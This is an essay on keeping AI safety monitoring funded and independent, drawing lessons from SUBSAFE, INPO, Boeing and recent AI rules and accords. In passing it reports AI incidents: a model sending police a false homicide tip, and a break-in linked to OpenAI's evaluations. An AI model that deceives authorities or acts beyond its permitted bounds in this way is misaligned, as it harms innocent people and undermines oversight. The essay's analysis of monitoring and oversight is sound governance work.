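Checking the shares is also difficult. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, with details such as its type, user and model, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, where research on model capability falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, but it would be a poor check on a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

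### Who can lift the rule

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by including prevention in the cost of production. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable models whenever they use tools, so a team planning a training run must also plan for the computing power the monitor needs. That budget grows with the number of runs, and nobody has to argue for it again each year. Staffing could work the same way if the plan for each new product had to include enough people to answer its alerts.

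OpenAI's executives made that rule and can suspend it. Google's approach has the same weakness, since its engineers published an example error budget policy that sends disputes to the chief technology officer. Some flexibility is necessary. A company that has frozen releases may need to ship an urgent change that its rule doesn't cover, and a developer may have good reason to borrow its upkeep engineers for a week during a real emergency.

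Exceptions do less damage if whoever grants one has to sign it, give a reason, and set a date for returning the time or computing power. Suppose a developer reserves a fifth of its monitoring team's hours for upkeep and allows exceptions on these terms. If an executive grants an exception before each of four releases in a row and the team never gets its hours back, anyone reading the record can see that the company has stopped protecting the work, even if the monitor hasn't missed anything yet.

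## Independent authority and outside requirements

The executive who can grant an exception to a safety rule is often also responsible for meeting the release date. Some industries have therefore given part of the decision to people without that responsibility, such as staff in a separate office, inspectors from other companies or regulators.

This can make neglect more expensive. The finance director in the earlier example rejected a monitor that cost $10 million a year because it would save the developer only $8 million. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance each year of discovering that the monitor is missing, and can then halt the work it should have covered. If a halt costs $20 million, going without the monitor costs the company another $10 million a year on average, even if no one gets hurt, so buying it becomes cheaper. If the inspector has only a 5% chance of noticing, the extra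 cost is $1 million a year and the director will still say no.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, according to testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). During the submarine's last shipyard visit, staff had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of this kind, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

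Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it recover from flooding. Three separate groups have to agree before a submarine gets its certificate. A programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety rules. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. If any of them finds a problem, it can stop the process until the problem is resolved. A submarine can't operate without a certificate, as the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* explains.

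The three groups base their judgments on signed records of welds, parts and tests, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Sullivan told Congress that without it there is no basis for certification, however well someone did the work. For a monitor at an AI developer, the equivalent would be a log showing that a staged violation reached a responder, not a manager's assurance that the monitor works.

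SUBSAFE also requires anyone who opens a certified system for repair to document the work and sign for it, and the Navy bases permission for unrestricted operation on periodic inspections of critical equipment. MIT kept running when it put off maintenance, but a submarine that misses an inspection can lose its permission to operate without restrictions, so the people who want it at sea have a reason to want the inspection done.

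The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, according to WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia. That comparison overstates the programme's effect, because only three of the 16 sank after 1945. But at that postwar rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would still have lost about ten submarines in the 60 years to 2023. Even if the true rate had been half that, the chance of losing no more than one would be only about 4%. Better submarines and training probably account for some of the improvement.

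The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Kroll and colleagues say that the programme covered the lost submarine *Scorpion*, and that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Sullivan says it was never certified and probably sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Both accounts could be partly right, because SUBSAFE did not reach the whole fleet until 1968, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs it. The Navy was therefore still sending uncertified submarines to sea during the programme's first five years.

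The programme itself has needed upkeep. In the mid-1980s a review found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had by then set up a more independent safety office. About 80% of today's audit team members come from other facilities that face the same audits, and auditors examine headquarters too. Every year staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Since 2021 an award named after the *Thresher* has recognised SUBSAFE work, a rare case of public credit for preventing something.

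An office with a veto needs enough engineers, or it will have to approve things it hasn't examined. Staffing was Sullivan's main worry in 2003. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but departures had left a net gain of only 300, and he doubted that it could keep overseeing the work properly under further cuts.

An AI developer could copy the Navy's three-way agreement for its riskiest runs. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations before the Hugging Face break-in, a second signatory might have asked for evidence that the models would behave differently this time. The signatory's salary and career would have to be independent of the head of research. A developer's signatory would also face more pressure than the Navy's, because the Navy can keep a submarine in port without losing customers to a rival.

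### INPO

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an outside inspector for their own plants that a presidential panel had recommended (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities. They score each plant from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, and report the score to the owner's chief executive, who also has to face other chief executives at industry meetings.

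The score affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Slides from a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, list changes of executive leadership among the results. That happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC, the industry's regulator, closed it in 1987 after finding that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management, and the company's top two executives left the next year.

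Significant events at US reactors fell from an average of 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997, by the NRC's count. It's hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every US nuclear utility belonged to it and the NRC was also getting stricter. Inspectors from both organisations missed an extreme case of neglect at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid over several years, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressurised water.

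Fear was one of several conditions that helped INPO. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says utilities committed themselves because they recognised that any one company's actions affect them all. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, former INPO head Ellis (2015) recalls 97 cancelled plants and a severe loss of public trust. The talk's subtitle raises the question of why the arrangement can't be replicated elsewhere. One likely reason is that most utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by admitting weaknesses to one another. INPO also keeps its reports confidential.

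INPO also had the backing of a government regulator. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, praised INPO as a complement to government regulation, "not a substitute" for it. His commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, separate from the industry's lobbyists. Oil companies instead set up their safety centre inside API, which lobbies for them.

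AI developers meet the first condition to some extent, since an incident at one can bring restrictions on all. But they compete fiercely, no US regulator can shut them down as the NRC can shut down a reactor, and no common insurer has much influence over them.

### How independence wore away at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best. For years, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

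A US House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did this work and responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing also argued that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways that pilots never learned about. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people.

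The FAA still formally had representatives at Boeing, but the managers who controlled their careers also wanted the aircraft certified on time. SUBSAFE tries to avoid this conflict by keeping its technical authority separate. NASA lost this separation before the *Columbia* accident. Shuttle managers first sat in on safety committees that were supposed to be independent of them, then became members, and eventually chaired some. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules for Boeing, giving the FAA a say over who represents it and forbidding companies to interfere with those representatives.

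### What now presses AI developers

The table shows how far the main rules and proposals go beyond requiring documents.

| Rule or proposal | Upkeep | Staffing | Authority to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In part | Yes, including money and computing power | The developer decides, but the European Commission can restrict a model's sale |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer has promised | No | No |
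| White House accord | Yes, in general terms | A team, of any size | No |
| Planned standards body | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Amodei's November proposals | Indirectly | No | Yes, for the government |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to fund ongoing safety work. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include pay and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking, and surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns.

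Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Even a 1% chance of such a fine would change the finance director's mind about the monitor. However, the Commission would first have to show that the monitoring team was too small, and the code doesn't define what counts as enough. The law also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it may not apply to a research model that a developer never plans to release.

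SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a developer uses only internally. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. If a company promises to test its monitors every month and doesn't, California can penalise it. But the company writes the promises and can keep them vague. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so in the example the monitor would still be a bad investment even if the company were certain to be caught and fined once.

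In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Like the nuclear maintenance rule, the accord addresses whether safeguards work. The internal team has to confirm that monitoring works as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.

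In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" hold its first board committee review, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

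A developer could meet all these dates with a team of two people, standards it wrote for itself and an auditor who hasn't started work. The accord doesn't give the team or the auditor authority to stop a run. It could still help a head of monitoring whose requests for staff have failed, because the board committee could also consider them. That depends largely on whether the committee sees the requests that managers refused.

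The accord carries no penalties, and President Trump calls it "morally binding". His AI task force has sounded stricter. After Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, the task force declared that reporting incidents and repairing the harm is "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Yet the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach, which ends in mid-February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

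Guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) issued on 3 December may affect a company's budget more. It tells federal prosecutors how to judge a company's compliance programme. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give a company credit for a programme that "devotes appropriate attention and resources" to AI, even if the programme fails to prevent misconduct. Prosecutors will also ask whether the company's records show what people decided, what warnings they had and what the AI did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). But the guidance creates no new duties, and it applies only when prosecutors suspect a crime.

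Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. The companies have yet to publish the body's terms, but INPO's history suggests it would need inspectors from competing companies, scores that reach each board, and some consequence for a bad score. If it only writes standards, it will probably do little for a neglected monitor.

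In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period could help most with upkeep, since staff would have two or three months to rebuild sandboxes and retest monitors for the stronger model. A company could also spend the time preparing its next training run. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but a government that can block training could also block Anthropic's.

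### Staff who raise concerns

Employees see the logs every day and can report problems between inspectors' occasional visits. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to whoever used it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

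These protections suit dramatic warnings better than ordinary ones. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who complains that alerts still go to someone who changed teams would struggle to meet that standard. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

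That gap matters because the accord asks companies to give evaluators access. Two days after signing it, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

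These details come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article whose three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers. It argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company does have to protect secrets, some of which could help an attacker, but if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of contact that outside evaluation depends on.

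Whatever happened, employees who deal with auditors now have reason to say less. A developer could reassure them by writing down what staff may tell an auditor without asking permission. It could also have its independent board committee review any dismissal of an employee who deals with auditors before it takes effect.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. The objection is sound, though Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

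*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how large the problem can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this for a random subset of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited polluted less.

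AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else assign the auditors. There are few qualified auditors and a handful of developers, so assignment couldn't be fully random, and auditors would still depend on the company for access. Rechecking their work would also be harder, because testing a monitor is more difficult than measuring a chimney's emissions. But these are reasons to adopt as much of the Gujarat system as possible, and the accord has so far adopted none of it.

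### Paperwork in place of repairs

Auditors find it easier to read a document than to test a safeguard, so audited companies produce documents. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls INPO bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Kroll and colleagues warn that producing documents can become a ritual, and that having many irrelevant documents can be worse than having none.

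An audit meant to show that a company values monitoring takes the monitoring team's time away from upkeep. If five engineers have 200 hours a week between them and an audit takes 60, they have 30% less time for repairs and alerts.

SUBSAFE requires a lot of paperwork and still seems to work, probably because each record describes something a person did to a physical part, and because the submarine can't go to sea without those records. An audit of an AI developer could work the same way, with little extra writing for the engineers, if the auditor staged violations, used deliberately broken graders, and read the logs the team already keeps.

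### Culture can't be installed

Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, raise a deeper objection. They argue that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and balance of power, whereas engineers tend to treat it as something a company can install. A company that copies another's practices may therefore get only the appearance of a safety culture. Appointing an official critic, for example, does little when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality.

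The National Academies give similar warnings, noting that fewer than half of organisational change programmes in a broad set of industries met their goals. Some companies require future executives to spend time in a safety job. This could raise the job's standing, but if people treat the posting as a formality, it breeds cynicism and can make the culture worse.

This argument is stronger against the EU code's surveys and safety-culture training than against independent authority. SUBSAFE's annual memorials might have achieved little without the power to withhold a certificate. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that permission to raise a concern isn't enough, and that it matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive.

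They also doubt that companies will bind themselves where safety conflicts with their interests, and think outside rules must bind them instead. Lévesque goes further and says leading AI companies ultimately resolve every such tension in favour of money. That is too strong, given that Anthropic froze its training environments for a month and OpenAI held back its largest run. But executives made those decisions and could have decided otherwise. Bank risk officers with high rank and pay had better results, though their banks could also dismiss them at will.

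A developer can decide in advance that the head of monitoring may halt any run, and that only the board committee may restart it over her objection. Writing the rule would take an afternoon, but staff will not believe it until she has halted an important run and kept her job.
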